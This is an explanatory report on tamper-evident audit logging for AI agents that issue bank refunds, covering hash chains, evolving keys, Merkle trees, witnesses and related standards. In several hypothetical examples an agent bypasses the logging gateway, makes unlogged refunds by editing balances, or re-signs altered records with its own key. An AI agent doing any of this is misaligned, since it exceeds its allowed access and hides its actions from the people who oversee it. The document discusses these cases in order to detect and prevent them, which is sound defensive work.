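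Recording of prompts and model outputs is also off by default. For live systems that handle sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing this content separately and linking to it from the trace, which would suit the bank.

Traces that follow the conventions can still miss actions. Under the conventions, developers should add tool calls by hand where automatic tracing doesn't cover them, but if they forget one, the trace doesn't show that it's missing. The conventions also allow sampling, in which a system keeps only some of its traces to save money. With a 10% sample, about nine in ten refunds would be missing by design, so the bank would have to exempt refunds from sampling or log them separately.

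The conventions are also unfinished. TrueFoundry (2026), a seller of AI infrastructure, found that they still had no official release on 21 August. A bank that uses them now should store the version number with each record, because field names may change.

### Recording before execution

If the gateway writes its record only after the payment, a crash between the two leaves a payment to the customer that is missing from the trail. The gateway can instead write the authorisation first and let the call through only once the log has confirmed the entry. A crash then leaves an authorisation without an outcome, so the auditor knows to check the payment system to see whether the $35 went out.

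Aegis, the call-checking tool that Nian and colleagues built, adds a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and the delay stayed within 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of 1,000 consecutive calls. Nobody would notice this delay, because a model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond. Waiting for a person's approval takes far longer.

Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in the test and wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). The researchers selected the attacks themselves, so a bank should expect worse results on attacks that nobody has prepared for. The test measured only calls that reached Aegis, so it doesn't show how many of an agent's calls might bypass such a tool.

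The rule also has to hold when the log is down. If the gateway lets refunds through during an outage, anyone who can cause an outage can create a gap in the trail.

### Making gaps visible

Numbering records can reveal some of the missing ones. If the gateway numbers its records and the log jumps from 4211 to 4213, then 4212 is missing. This only works if records are numbered before the point where they get lost. If the log assigns numbers on arrival, a record lost on the way never gets one and the sequence looks complete. A gap doesn't always mean a lost record, because some databases skip numbers when they cancel a half-finished entry. The Flight Recorder has a sequence counter, which can reveal missing records but not actions that never reached the recorder.

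An auditor also can't tell from a sequence that its latest records are missing until a higher number arrives. To help with this, the gateway could send the log a heartbeat every minute, a short message with the time and the last number it used. If a heartbeat gives 4217 and the log ends at 4215, two records are missing or late. If an hour passes with heartbeats but no refunds, the gateway was running and received none. If an hour passes with neither, the auditor doesn't know what happened. Regular heartbeats don't prove that agents were using the gateway, and an attacker who controlled it could keep sending heartbeats while dropping selected records.

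Start and end markers do a similar job for longer steps. If the trail shows that policy-agent-03 started a check but not that it finished, either the check failed or a record got lost. Without a start marker, the auditor can't tell whether the check took place. Nian and colleagues make the same point about their measure of lifecycle coverage, which counts only phases known to have occurred. They suggest markers may be needed to distinguish phases that didn't happen from those that happened but went unrecorded, and leave the problem open.

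The bank can reduce that uncertainty by deciding in advance which steps every refund must have. Someone can then investigate any refund above $25 that has no approval record. This works less well when the agent is free to choose its steps, for example when it decides how many documents to read.

Blank fields cause the same confusion on a smaller scale. An empty approver field could mean that the refund needed no approval, that nobody gave one, or that the approval system failed to pass on the name. The bank could write "unknown" when a name fails to arrive, much as Mishra and Sharad's gateway marks actions that lack a delegation. A sudden rise in "unknown" entries would also alert staff that a system had stopped passing on identifiers.

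### Closing the other routes

None of these signals helps if an agent contacts the payment system directly. Mishra and Sharad acknowledge that their design gives no direct signal of such an action, and leave the organisation to force traffic through the gateway.

The most effective way to prevent refunds from bypassing the gateway is to give the payment credentials only to the gateway. Without them, the agent can't issue a refund directly through the payment system, so the bank has no such refunds to detect.

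The bank has to find every way to reach the payment system without going through the gateway. An old API key may still work, an agent may be able to use an employee's open browser window, and administrators usually have emergency access. The bank could set the payment system to reject all refunds from outside the gateway except those made with emergency access, and to alert someone whenever an administrator uses that access. An employee who enters a refund by hand would also have to go through the gateway, which helps put people's and agents' actions in the same trail.

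Scanning the agent's code before release might find some of these routes, along with tool calls that lack logging. Nian and colleagues scanned six well-known open-source agent projects and reported 617 security weaknesses, 269 of them critical. Almost two thirds involved tools that accepted unchecked input from the model. The researchers argue that projects with such weaknesses are unlikely to produce trustworthy records, which is plausible, but the scan didn't measure how many actions the projects failed to record. They list predicting a record's gaps from the code as an open problem.

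### 1,000 refunds and 970 records

Reconciliation means comparing two records of the same activity and investigating the differences. Suppose the payment system shows 1,000 refunds in November, and the bank finds a matching entry in the audit trail for 970 of them:

coverage = 970 / 1,000 = 97%

Some of the other 30 refunds may have entries that lost their request number or that fall in a different month because an employee approved the refund just before midnight. Someone may also have entered refunds by hand, or an agent may have bypassed the gateway. The bank has to investigate each one. It should also look for refunds that the trail lists as paid but the payment system never sent.

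The percentage of matched actions can be high even when the most important actions are missing. If the 970 matched refunds were $35 each and the other 30 were $2,000 each, the trail would cover 97% of the refunds but only 36% of the money refunded.

Now suppose that all the refunds were $35, and that an agent made 20 more by changing customers' balances directly in the bank's database. Neither the payment system nor the trail recorded them. The true coverage is lower:

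coverage = 970 / (1,000 + 20) = 95.1%

The bank can't do this calculation because it doesn't know about the 20. Its two logs would look the same if the number were 0 or 500. If the matches are correct, the 970 matched refunds therefore show that coverage is at most 97%, but the logs set no useful lower limit.

Statistics can help if the two logs miss refunds independently of each other. Biologists use this method to estimate how many animals they failed to catch. Imagine that the trail also contains 10 genuine refunds that the payment system lacks, because the bank sent them by cheque. Among refunds in the trail, the payment system then lacks one for every 97 that it has. If the same ratio held for refunds outside the trail, the 30 found only in the payment system would suggest this many in neither log:

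30 × 10 / 970 ≈ 0.3

But independence is a poor assumption here. A power cut may stop both logs at once, and someone who is hiding refunds will try to avoid both. The estimate would be 0.3 even with the 20 hidden refunds.

A third record is more useful, especially one that has to balance. If the account that funds refunds fell by $35,700 and the payment system shows only $35,000 in refunds, $700 is unaccounted for, the value of 20 refunds. A dishonest insider would have to falsify the accounts as well, and a customer might still notice an unexpected payment.

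Many actions don't leave such a trace. If the agent reads 20 customers' files through an unlogged database connection, no balance changes and the customers see nothing. The bank is more likely to catch a missing record later if money moved, so it needs to be stricter about closing unlogged routes to sensitive data than unlogged routes to money.

### When the logs are gone

An auditor may have to work from whatever survives, such as backups, emails and the finished text of a report. Nian and colleagues describe a way to recover authorship from text alone. While each agent writes, the system slightly shifts the agent's word choices according to a secret key. Readers can't see the pattern, but an auditor with the keys can estimate which agent wrote each passage.

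In tests with four to six agents, the method credited 82% to 87% of tokens (words or parts of words) to the right agent. In a harder test that stripped all the agents' identities, its score fell to between 22% and 24%, while other methods scored 0% to 4%. Random guessing among four agents would credit about 25% of tokens correctly, so the other methods' near-zero scores suggest that the test used a stricter measure than a simple count of tokens. Even so, an auditor would have no reliable answer for most of the text. The tests also didn't include an attacker who tried to remove the marks.

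For the refund, the method might show that policy-agent-03 wrote the sentence "the policy allows this refund". It couldn't show who sent the $35, because a payment contains no wording to mark. The bank would also need to have been marking text before it lost the logs, and a customer that rents a model often can't control how the model picks its words. The payment system's record and a backup of the gateway's log would be far more useful.

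### Can hardware vouch for the recorder?

A gateway administrator could replace the program with a version that leaves refunds above $1,000 out of the log. Remote attestation, in which hardware vouches for the software on a machine, can reveal the switch. A typical check works like this:

1. As the gateway's machine starts, a security chip or the processor stores hashes of the software that loads.
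2. A separate computer, the verifier, sends the machine a new random number.
3. The hardware signs the hashes and the number with a secret key that is meant never to leave it.
4. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the approved version.

The random number stops the machine from replaying an old answer. The bank can also give the gateway the payment credentials only if it passes the check, so that a modified gateway can't send refunds. Agents would then have to use the gateway, and the gateway would have to run the approved software.

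The check shows which program started, but not whether the program records everything it should. An approved version with a bug that fails to record any refund in euros would still pass. A program that an attacker takes over after it starts may also pass, because the hashes describe what loaded earlier. Repeated checks can shorten the time a takeover goes unnoticed only if they examine the running program again. Bindschaedler and colleagues warn that once an attacker fully controls the machine, nobody can rely on the new entries it writes.

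The bank also has to trust the hardware's maker, and researchers with physical access to machines have broken several protections of this kind. Software updates create a more ordinary weakness, because each one changes the hashes and someone at the bank has to approve the new ones. If that person also administers the gateway, they can approve the version that leaves out large refunds, and the hardware will correctly report that the approved software is running.

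## How do hash chains and signatures expose a changed log?

Even if a gateway records every refund, an outside attacker, a dishonest administrator or an agent with too many permissions may later control the machine that stores the log. According to Ma and Tsudik's *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, an experienced attacker often attacks the logging system first, to hide the break-in or to frame someone innocent. Whoever controls the machine can edit a record, delete one from the middle, change the order or cut off the latest records.

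### A chain of three records

Hashing each record separately would reveal an edit but not a deletion, because the hashes of the remaining records would still match. A hash chain links the records:

h(i) = H(record(i), h(i−1))

Here *H* is the hash function and h(0) is a fixed starting value, such as a row of zeros. Each hash depends on its own record and, through the previous hash, on every earlier record. The logging system stores h(i) next to record *i*.

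Suppose an intruder changes the refund approval so that it names employee 2977 instead of employee 3140. An auditor then recomputes the chain from the start. The hashes in the table are invented, and real ones usually have 64 characters.

| Record | Stored hash | Recomputed hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Employee 2208 requests a $35 refund | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2. Employee ~~3140~~ 2977 approves it | a94b | e316 |
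| 3. The payment system sends $35 | 52d0 | 08f7 |

The first mismatch is at record 2, which the intruder changed. Record 3 is unchanged but fails too, because its hash depends on the hash of record 2. If the intruder also replaces the stored a94b with e316, record 2 passes and the first mismatch moves to record 3. Deleting the approval, or swapping it with the payment, also breaks the chain.

In Sharif's Agent Audit Trail, each record contains the hash of the whole previous record, so a change to record 2 makes the check fail at record 3. The chain doesn't protect the newest record until another record is added after it.

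### Two weaknesses of a bare chain

If the intruder deletes record 3, the two remaining records still form a valid chain. The auditor sees a refund that someone approved but the bank apparently never paid. To notice the deletion, the auditor needs to know from another source how many records there should be or what the latest hash was.

The intruder can also change record 2 and recompute every later hash, since an ordinary computer can hash a million short records in seconds. As with a single record, the auditor can expose the change only if h(2) or a later hash was saved beforehand out of the intruder's reach.

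### Why records need one fixed format

A hash function works on bytes and ignores what they mean. These two lines describe the same refund but have different hashes:

```
{"account":"8812","amount":"35.00"}
{"amount":"35.00","account":"8812"}
```

If a database returned the fields in a different order, an honest log would look altered. A canonical format prevents this by allowing only one way to write each record. Sharif requires the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, which fixes the order of fields and the format of numbers, and forbids any alternative. Bindschaedler and colleagues chose a binary format called CBOR for their Flight Recorder because they consider JSON too error-prone for hashing, partly because Unicode can store a letter such as "é" in two ways. Standard CBOR allows both ways too, so the bank should keep the exact bytes it hashed.

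The format also has to show where one field ends and the next begins. If the logging system just joined the account number 8812 to the amount 35, it would hash "881235". Account 881 with an amount of 235 would give the same text, so an intruder could substitute one for the other without changing the hash.

### Signatures, keyed hashes and the agent

Anyone can recompute a bare chain because the calculation uses no secret. A keyed hash, also called a message authentication code (MAC), adds a secret key to the calculation. *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026), a paper on controls for autonomous agents, applies a keyed hash to each record's number, its contents and the previous value in the chain.

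The paper proves that this works by considering an intruder who lacks the key but presents a changed log that passes the check. At the first record that differs from the original, the previous value in the chain is still the same, because all the earlier records are the same. The intruder must therefore have produced a valid keyed hash for an input that the real system never processed, which a sound keyed hash makes practically impossible. The proof doesn't cover a log whose end has been cut off, because none of the remaining records differ from the original, so the paper uses a separate checkpoint to detect that.

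An auditor needs the secret key to check a keyed hash, and could use that key to forge records. Digital signatures avoid this problem because checking them requires only the public key, though signatures take more computation. The bank could let a regulator check signed records without giving it the ability to write them.

Both methods fail if an agent can use the key. Signatures are optional in Sharif's format, and the agent makes them with its own private key, so refund-agent-17 could write a different version of a record and sign that instead.

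The bank should therefore have a separate logging service sign the records on a machine where agents can't run commands. Any special hardware that holds the key should also count the records and never sign a second version of record 2. Otherwise an intruder who can't copy the key could still use it to sign a changed log.

Agents' own signatures are still useful alongside the service's. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) proposes a system for groups of AI agents and robots in which each agent signs its messages and a separate recorder signs each batch. The system's guarantees assume that nobody steals a key. The paper doesn't count a false message signed with an agent's own valid key as an attack on the record, because the record correctly attributes the message to that agent. If policy-agent-03 signed a false statement that the policy allowed a refund, the bank would have good evidence of which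 agent made the mistake.

*CUSTOS* (2026) is a security design that combines a hash chain with signatures. It claims to detect changes only after the log's current hash has been anchored, meaning placed somewhere the log's keeper cannot alter, and only while the signing key is safe.

### Keys that last for one record

A logging service needs its key all day, so an intruder who takes over the machine will probably find it. With an ordinary key, the intruder could then rewrite and re-sign years of records. In 1998, Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, proposed using a different key for every record. On the bank's gateway, a simplified version would work like this:

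1. Before the log starts, the gateway and a trusted machine elsewhere share a secret key, A(1).
2. For each record, the gateway computes the chain's hash h(i) and a keyed hash of it, MAC(A(i), h(i)), and stores both.
3. The gateway computes the next key, A(i+1) = H(A(i)), and immediately destroys A(i).

An intruder who breaks in after record 3 is written finds only A(4). Hash functions are easy to compute forwards and practically impossible to reverse, so the intruder can't work out the earlier keys from A(4) and can't make a valid keyed hash for a false approval in record 2. The trusted machine still has A(1), from which it can work out every later key and check the whole log.

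Cryptographers call this property forward integrity. In *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography* (2001, first version 1998), Bellare and Yee gave formal definitions and proofs for a wider family of such methods. These methods use a generator that produces a series of keys and whose current state doesn't reveal the earlier ones. Any good keyed hash can then use those keys, and Bellare and Yee apply the result to logs that have to survive a break-in.

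This protection depends on destroying every copy of the old keys. If the gateway runs on a virtual machine and the bank saves a snapshot of its memory at noon, the snapshot contains the key in use at noon. An intruder who finds the snapshot at three can forge every record since noon.

The scheme doesn't protect records that the gateway writes after the takeover, because the intruder has the current key and decides what to log. The record in progress at that moment is also at risk if the intruder gets in before the key changes. The bank should doubt every record from the earliest time the intruder could have had access, even if the record's keyed hash is valid, just as it should after a break-in on an agent's computer.

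Schneier and Kelsey point out that their method is unnecessary if the machine can send each record straight to a trusted machine over a reliable connection. A bank's gateway can usually do this, so evolving keys would mainly protect records still waiting to be sent, such as those on an employee's offline laptop.

### Attacks on evolving keys

Ten years later, Ma and Tsudik described two attacks on the method. In a truncation attack, the intruder deletes the records from just before the break-in, which are most likely to show how it happened. The intruder can't add anything after the cut, because the key for the next position no longer exists. But the shortened log is still valid, and the gateway appears to have had nothing to record after that point.

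Regular heartbeats in the log would make the silence suspicious. Ma and Tsudik object that writing records at a fixed rate wastes computing power and storage. That matters for the medical implants they had in mind, but one extra record a minute would add little load to a bank's systems.

The other attack works when an auditor checks only the newest keyed hash. Schneier and Kelsey had written that this check was essentially enough, since the newest hash in the chain depends on all the earlier records. But an intruder who breaks in at 15:00 can change the 14:02 approval, recompute the ordinary hash chain up to the present, and use the current key to compute the newest record's keyed hash. That keyed hash is then valid, but the one from 14:02 no longer matches, so the auditor has to check every keyed hash to find the change.

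Ma and Tsudik detect truncation by combining all the keyed hashes or signatures into one running value and erasing the individual ones. An intruder who wanted to shorten the log would need the running value from an earlier moment, which the system has overwritten. If the check fails, however, the auditor knows that something in the log is wrong but not which record.

A bank should be cautious about adopting such methods straight from research papers, even methods with a mathematical proof of security. Gutmann (2017), in *Security proofs prove non-failproof*, reports on a paper that broke three secure logging schemes, each with such a proof.

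### Protecting the operating system's log

Evolving keys are used in operating system logs that record which programs start and which files they open. An attacker who breaks into a machine often begins with few privileges and then gains full control. The log contains the steps of the attack, but many systems put new records in a queue before writing them to disk. An attacker who gains full control quickly enough can change the records still in the queue.

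Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, built a system called Nitro that processes each record inside the core of Linux as soon as the record appears. It keeps one running value *T* and updates it with a new key *K* every time:

T(i) = T(i−1) ⊕ MAC(K(i), record(i))

The symbol ⊕ stands for a way of combining two strings of bits that anyone can undo by applying it again. To remove the last record from *T*, an intruder would need that record's keyed hash, but Nitro has already overwritten the key needed to compute it. Nitro also saves an encrypted copy of *T* from time to time, so an auditor can tell roughly where in the log a change occurred. An older system, KennyLoggings, stored its values unencrypted, so an intruder could cut off the end of its log and put back an old value that matched what was left.

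The researchers tested Nitro against QuickLog2, which also makes changes detectable, and eAudit, which is fast but doesn't. They also added Nitro's cryptography to eAudit without redesigning the rest. The table shows the share of records each system lost in three of the seven stress tests.

| Task | QuickLog2 | eAudit with added cryptography | eAudit | Nitro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated mail server | 93.9% | 35.7% | 1.9% | 0.4% |
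| Reading and writing files | 98.0% | 52.1% | 4.9% | 2.2% |
| Compiling Linux | 30.9% | 9.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

These losses happened because the systems couldn't keep up and dropped records, not because of tampering. Nitro does better partly because each processor core has its own key and running value, so the cores don't wait for each other. It also added less computing time than QuickLog2, between a twenty-fifth and a tenth as much in the stress tests and between a tenth and half as much in more ordinary tasks such as web browsing.

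The researchers designed both Nitro and the comparison. A bank's gateway would rarely be as busy as these machines, but an attacker could overload a machine on purpose, so a bank that buys such a system should ask how many records it drops under heavy load. Zhao and colleagues also offer a faster version that leaves out repeated events, but they recommend the full version for financial platforms.

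Speed is hardly a concern for a log of agents' actions. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured a median delay of 48 microseconds per event with all of the Flight Recorder's protections turned on, less than a hundredth of the time Aegis takes to check a tool call. In their tests, the Flight Recorder detected every edit, deletion and reordering. Any correct hash chain with a safely stored copy of its latest hash would do the same, so the result mainly shows that their software works.

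### What regulated firms usually deploy

Cryptography can reveal deletions but not prevent them, so Schneier and Kelsey suggested keeping logs on write-once disks or paper. They mentioned that the astronomer Cliff Stoll had once attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose. Regulated firms now usually rent write-once storage from a cloud provider.

Object Lock, a feature of Amazon Web Services (AWS), has two modes. In governance mode, staff with special permission can still delete a record or change how long it stays locked. In compliance mode, AWS says that nobody, including the account's most powerful user, can delete or overwrite a record while it is locked, or shorten the lock. A bank that worries its own administrators might tamper with records needs compliance mode.

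Even compliance mode has gaps. Akamai's *Use Object Lock to protect data*, which describes a similar service, says that the protection also ends if someone deletes the whole account. Users can also add a marker that hides a locked record from ordinary listings, so an auditor who doesn't ask for all versions may wrongly conclude that it is gone. Write-once storage also preserves whatever it receives, including false records and records that an intruder changed on the gateway before they arrived.

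The other common safeguard is to have different people run the payment system and the log store. That way, an administrator who sends money to a friend can't delete the evidence without a colleague's help. This costs little, but it fails if the two administrators collude or if one stolen password opens both systems.

Cloud providers also offer signed summaries of their own logs. AWS CloudTrail records what people and programs do in a customer's cloud account. AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure* describes an hourly digest file that lists the past hour's log files and their hashes. Each digest also includes the previous digest's signature, so the digests form a chain. AWS's *Custom implementations of CloudTrail log file integrity validation* describes how an auditor can check this chain by verifying a digest's signature with a public key, comparing each log file's hash with the one in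 the digest, and then moving to the previous digest.

AWS CloudTrail hashes each log file on delivery and signs the digests with its own private key, according to a guide from the technical publisher Packt. A bank administrator who later edits a log file therefore can't sign a matching digest. The bank still has to trust AWS, which could sign a false one.

AWS warns that the standard checking command covers only log files that a digest lists, so an auditor should ignore any extra files in the folder. The bank should also confirm that integrity validation is on. AWS's *Enabling log file integrity validation for CloudTrail* says that it is on by default for new trails, but customers who use the command line have to request it. CloudTrail would show that someone changed the permissions on the refund database, but not that employee 3140 approved a refund, so the bank would have to produce its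 own digests for refund approvals.

| Method | Changes to older records | Removal of the latest records | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare hash chain | Detects them if the auditor has a saved hash | Detects it only with a saved hash or count | Recomputing the chain when nobody saved a hash |
| Chain with signatures or keyed hashes | Detects them | Detects it only with a saved hash or count | A stolen or misused key |
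| Evolving keys | Detects them, even after a break-in | Detects it with heartbeats or a running value | Surviving copies of old keys |
| Signed hourly digests | Detects them | Detects it if a listed file or an expected digest is missing | A dishonest or compromised signer |
| Write-once storage | Prevents them | Prevents it once the records are stored | Tampering before storage, or deletion of the account |
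| Separate administrators | Makes them harder | Makes it harder | Collusion, or one password for both systems |

Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain with write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. That seems right for the refund log, provided the gateway sends each record to storage immediately and a different team controls the storage account. Evolving keys would add little unless records often had to wait at the gateway before being sent to storage.

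## How can outsiders check a log without trusting its keeper?

Write-once storage and separate administrators protect the refund log from a dishonest employee, but not from the bank itself. Suppose an outside payment company sent the $35, and the two companies later disagree about whether anyone at the bank approved it. The bank runs the log, owns the signing key and pays for the storage, so the payment company has little reason to trust the records the bank produces. The payment company needs to check that the approval is in the log and that the bank hasn't rewritten the log since, preferably without reading about the bank's other customers.

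A hash chain is poorly suited to checking one old record, because to connect that record to the newest hash, the payment company would have to work through every later record.

### A tree with eight records

A Merkle tree arranges the hashes in a tree instead of a chain. Its single top value, the root, depends on every record below it. For a log of eight records, the bank builds the tree in four steps:

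1. Hash each record, which gives h1 to h8.
2. Hash these in pairs: h12 = H(h1, h2), and likewise h34, h56 and h78.
3. Hash the results in pairs: h1234 = H(h12, h34) and h5678 = H(h56, h78).
4. Hash the last two values: root = H(h1234, h5678).

```
                      root
               /                \
          h1234                  h5678
         /     \                /     \
      h12       h34          h56       h78
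     /   \     /   \        /   \     /   \
    h1   h2   h3   h4      h5   h6   h7   h8
```

Suppose record 3 is the approval, and the payment company saved the root at the time. To prove that the approval was in the log, the bank sends record 3 and three hashes: h4, h12 and h5678. The payment company then computes:

h3 = H(record 3)

h34 = H(h3, h4)

h1234 = H(h12, h34)

root = H(h1234, h5678)

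If the result equals the saved root, record 3 was in the log. This is an inclusion proof. If the bank had changed the approver's name, h3 and every hash above it would be different.

The proof for a log of *n* records needs about log₂ *n* hashes, so each doubling of the log adds one hash. A log of a million records needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

Real systems also need to distinguish records from pairs of hashes. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), a specification for public logs of website certificates, puts one marker in front of a record before hashing it and a different one in front of a pair of hashes. Without the markers, the bank could present the pair h1 and h2 as if it were a record, and the proof would pass.

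The number of records is also rarely a power of two. Laurie and colleagues leave the tree lopsided, while the Flight Recorder repeats the last hash to fill the gap. Repeating the hash gives a log of seven records the same root as a log of eight in which the seventh record appears twice. An auditor should therefore check the sequence numbers before concluding that the bank paid a refund twice.

### Proving that a log has only grown

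The root changes whenever the bank adds records, so a proof against today's root doesn't show that the bank left last month's records alone. A consistency proof does. Suppose the payment company saved the root when the log had six records:

old root = H(h1234, h56)

The log now has eight. The bank sends h1234, h56 and h78, and the payment company uses them to compute both the old root and the new one:

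new root = H(h1234, H(h56, h78))

If both results are right, the first six records are the same in both logs. If the bank had changed record 2 in the meantime, it would need one value of h1234 for the old root and a different one for the new root, but the proof contains only one. For a million records, the proof needs at most 21 hashes.

Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, worked out how to use Merkle trees in this way for a log whose keeper nobody trusts. They tested a prototype on 80 million system messages, made by replaying four million real ones 20 times. Laurie and colleagues describe their tree as essentially the same, except in how it handles lopsided trees.

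| What they measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Proof that one random message is in the log | 3 KB, against as much as 800 MB with a hash chain |
| Messages added per second, with a signature for each | 1,750 |
| Messages added per second, if other processors make the signatures | 10,500 |
| Inclusion proofs per second for recent messages | 8,600 |
| Inclusion proofs per second for messages anywhere in the log | 32 |
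| Storage for the tree | 13.6 GB, on top of 14.0 GB of messages |

The tests used one core of a desktop processor from the 2000s, so a bank today should do better. The rate fell from 8,600 proofs a second to 32 because the prototype had to fetch old parts of the tree from a slow disk. Even at 32 a second, a regulator who wanted proofs for 10,000 old refunds would wait only about five minutes.

Crosby and Wallach stress that these checks work only if someone asks for proofs. A keeper who knows that nobody will check a record can change it without being caught. In their design, whoever adds a record must immediately send the new signed root to auditors, at least one of whom must be honest.

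### What an inclusion proof leaves out

The bank could prove that employee 3140 approved the refund in record 3 without mentioning record 7, in which the employee withdrew the approval. A proof shows that an entry is in the log, but not that it is the latest one on its subject, as Valsorda notes in *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, a guide to adding a publicly checkable log to an online service. For now, a monitor has to download the whole log to be sure. Valsorda and others are working on an index that would avoid this, and expected it to be ready before the end of 2026.

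Crosby and Wallach proposed a partial way to check search results. Each point in the tree has a label that summarises the records below it, such as which employees they name, and the hash covers the label. When an auditor asks for every record that names employee 3140, the bank may leave out a branch only if its label shows that no record in it names that employee. The auditor still has to spot-check that the labels match the records.

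### Two logs, two audiences

Now suppose the bank keeps two versions of the log. The regulator's version shows employee 3140 approving the refund before the payment, so the bank's controls appear to work. The payment company's version has no approval, so the company appears to have paid without one. Showing different versions of one log to different people is called a split view, or equivocation.

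Neither the regulator nor the payment company can detect this from its own copy. Each version is a proper Merkle tree with a root that the bank has signed. Each grows without changing its earlier entries, so every inclusion and consistency proof passes.

The two organisations can catch the bank only by comparing roots. If they hold different signed roots for a log of eight records, the bank's signatures prove that it kept two versions. If their roots are for logs of different lengths, they can ask the bank for a consistency proof, which it won't be able to produce. But the bank knows that a regulator and a payment company don't normally exchange hashes.

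### How Certificate Transparency uses public logs

The web has a similar problem with certificates, which browsers use to confirm that they have reached the real website. Many organisations, called certification authorities, can issue them. If an authority makes a mistake or an attacker breaks into it, a stranger may get a valid certificate for the bank's web address.

Certificate Transparency responds with public logs. An authority submits each certificate to one or more logs, and each log's operator returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate within a set time. Browsers such as Chrome reject certificates that come without such promises. The bank can then use a monitor, a service that watches the logs for certificates with the bank's address. According to Laurie and colleagues, a monitor repeats these steps:

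1. Fetch the log's latest root and check the operator's signature.
2. Download every new entry.
3. Check that the entries produce that root.
4. Look for certificates that the owner of the address didn't expect.

The logs make it likely that the bank will eventually find out about a false certificate, but they don't stop anyone from issuing one. A log's operator can take the full time allowed to add a certificate and can also show monitors a root that old, so a false certificate can stay hidden for twice that time.

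The operator of a public log can still show different versions to different people (a split view), though doing so is riskier for the operator because many people hold copies. Laurie and colleagues concede that this is possible and that users therefore have to treat each log as a trusted third party. They suggest that users compare roots, a technique known as gossip, but don't define how. *Gossiping in CT* (Nordberg, Gillmor and Ritter, 2018), an IETF draft that expired that July, describes three ways to do it.

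An honest operator can also ruin a log. IPng, which runs several certificate logs, retired one in September 2025 after a software bug put wrong data at two entries in its Merkle tree. A bank should therefore decide in advance how it would close a damaged log and start a new one. The first record of the new log could contain the last root of the old one.

### Witnesses

Newer logs that grew out of Certificate Transparency use witnesses, outside organisations that check and sign each new root. For the refund log, a witness would work like this:

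1. The bank sends the witness its new signed root, with a consistency proof from the last root that the witness saw.
2. The witness checks the proof, adds its own signature and stores the new root in place of the old one.
3. The bank attaches the witnesses' signatures to its inclusion proofs.
4. The payment company accepts a proof only if enough witnesses have signed the root.

An honest witness won't sign two conflicting versions, so the bank would need different witnesses for each. Suppose there are ten witnesses and the payment company asks for three signatures. The bank could get three witnesses to sign one version and the other seven to sign the version for the regulator. Valsorda therefore says monitors (here, the regulator) need signatures from at least eight of the ten. Three and eight add up to more than ten, so at least one witness would have to sign both versions.

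If up to *f* of the *n* witnesses are dishonest, the number that the payment company requires (*c*) and the number that the regulator requires (*m*) have to satisfy:

c + m > n + f

Valsorda's own demonstration, a server that looks up people's encryption keys, shows why *f* matters. The server requires signatures from two of three witnesses, and Geomys, Valsorda's organisation, runs both the server and one of the witnesses. If Geomys were dishonest, it could sign two versions of the log and get the second signature for each from a different outside witness. Both versions would then have enough signatures, although neither outside witness had done anything wrong. A bank should therefore leave its own witness out of the count.

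Witnesses need little equipment because each stores only the latest root of every log it watches. Valsorda reports that witnesses added less than a second to each update and that some operators offer the service free. Adding the log, the privacy features and the witnesses to the server took fewer than 500 lines of code.

Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains that witnesses don't look at what a log contains, so someone else has to check whether the entries make sense. A witness would sign the root of a log full of invented approvals. The bank could also hide recent records by showing an auditor an old root with genuine signatures. Valsorda's first version had this weakness, and the fix was to check the time on the witnesses' signatures.

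Few independent witnesses are available yet. Transparency.dev reports 15 devices with custodians around the world, but counts them as one witness when it comes to reputation because Google's TrustFabric team is behind all of them. TrustFabric also runs test witnesses and, according to Transparency.dev, is still preparing one for production use. IPng's *Certificate Transparency* page lists a trial witness that has handled 50,000 logs in load tests and a production witness still under construction. A bank that wanted witnesses now would probably have to recruit its own, such as its external auditor and the payment company.

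Web certificates may eventually rely on outside checkers too. The IETF's draft *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2025) would have each authority keep a log of everything it issues and would put the checkers' signatures in the certificate itself.

### Receipts for signed statements

The IETF has generalised Certificate Transparency into an architecture called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust), published as an RFC in June 2026. Its main purpose is to help buyers check claims about software, such as a supplier's list of components.

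A supplier signs a statement and sends it to a transparency service. The service checks the signature and whether the statement meets its rules, adds the statement to an append-only log and returns a receipt. The receipt contains a signed inclusion proof, so anyone with the service's public key can check the receipt offline. The standard's sample receipt comes from a log of eight statements and contains three hashes, like the proof for the refund approval.

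For the refund, the bank's gateway could sign a statement that employee 3140 approved request 4471 and register it with a service that the payment company also accepts. The gateway could submit only a hash of the approval to keep the customer's details private. The payment company could then refuse to send money without a receipt. This follows the standard's advice not to accept statements that lack one, and would give the bank a strong reason to register every approval.

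The service must also put its own rules in the log, so an auditor can later repeat the checks that applied at the time. But a receipt, like a signature, doesn't show that the statement is true. Unless the service guarantees otherwise, the order of statements in the log may differ from the order in which people signed them, so an auditor can't rely on their positions to tell whether the approval came before the payment.

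SCITT requires a service to prevent split views but doesn't prescribe a method. It mentions special hardware, agreement among several computers and cryptographic evidence as possibilities, so a bank should ask which one a provider uses.

The standard also lets a service whose key has been stolen roll its log back to a point before the theft and issue new receipts. This may be necessary after a real theft, but a dishonest service could invent a theft to remove awkward statements. The payment company should keep its old receipts, which would show that something had been there.

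### Where to anchor a root

All these checks depend on an outsider having a root that the bank can't alter. The simplest way to anchor a root is to give it to people with opposing interests. In Du and Chen's design, a factory's operator, its insurer, the machine vendor and the regulator all hold the same root for each batch of messages.

Bindschaedler and colleagues compare more formal methods. The first four columns of the table follow their comparison, and the last adds how each method handles split views.

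| Method | Whom or what an outsider must trust | Cost per record | What survives if the bank fails | Does it expose a split view? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed digest | Whoever holds the signing key | Negligible | Digests already delivered to others | Only if recipients compare them |
| Trusted timestamp | The timestamping authority | Low | Timestamps that others have copied | No |
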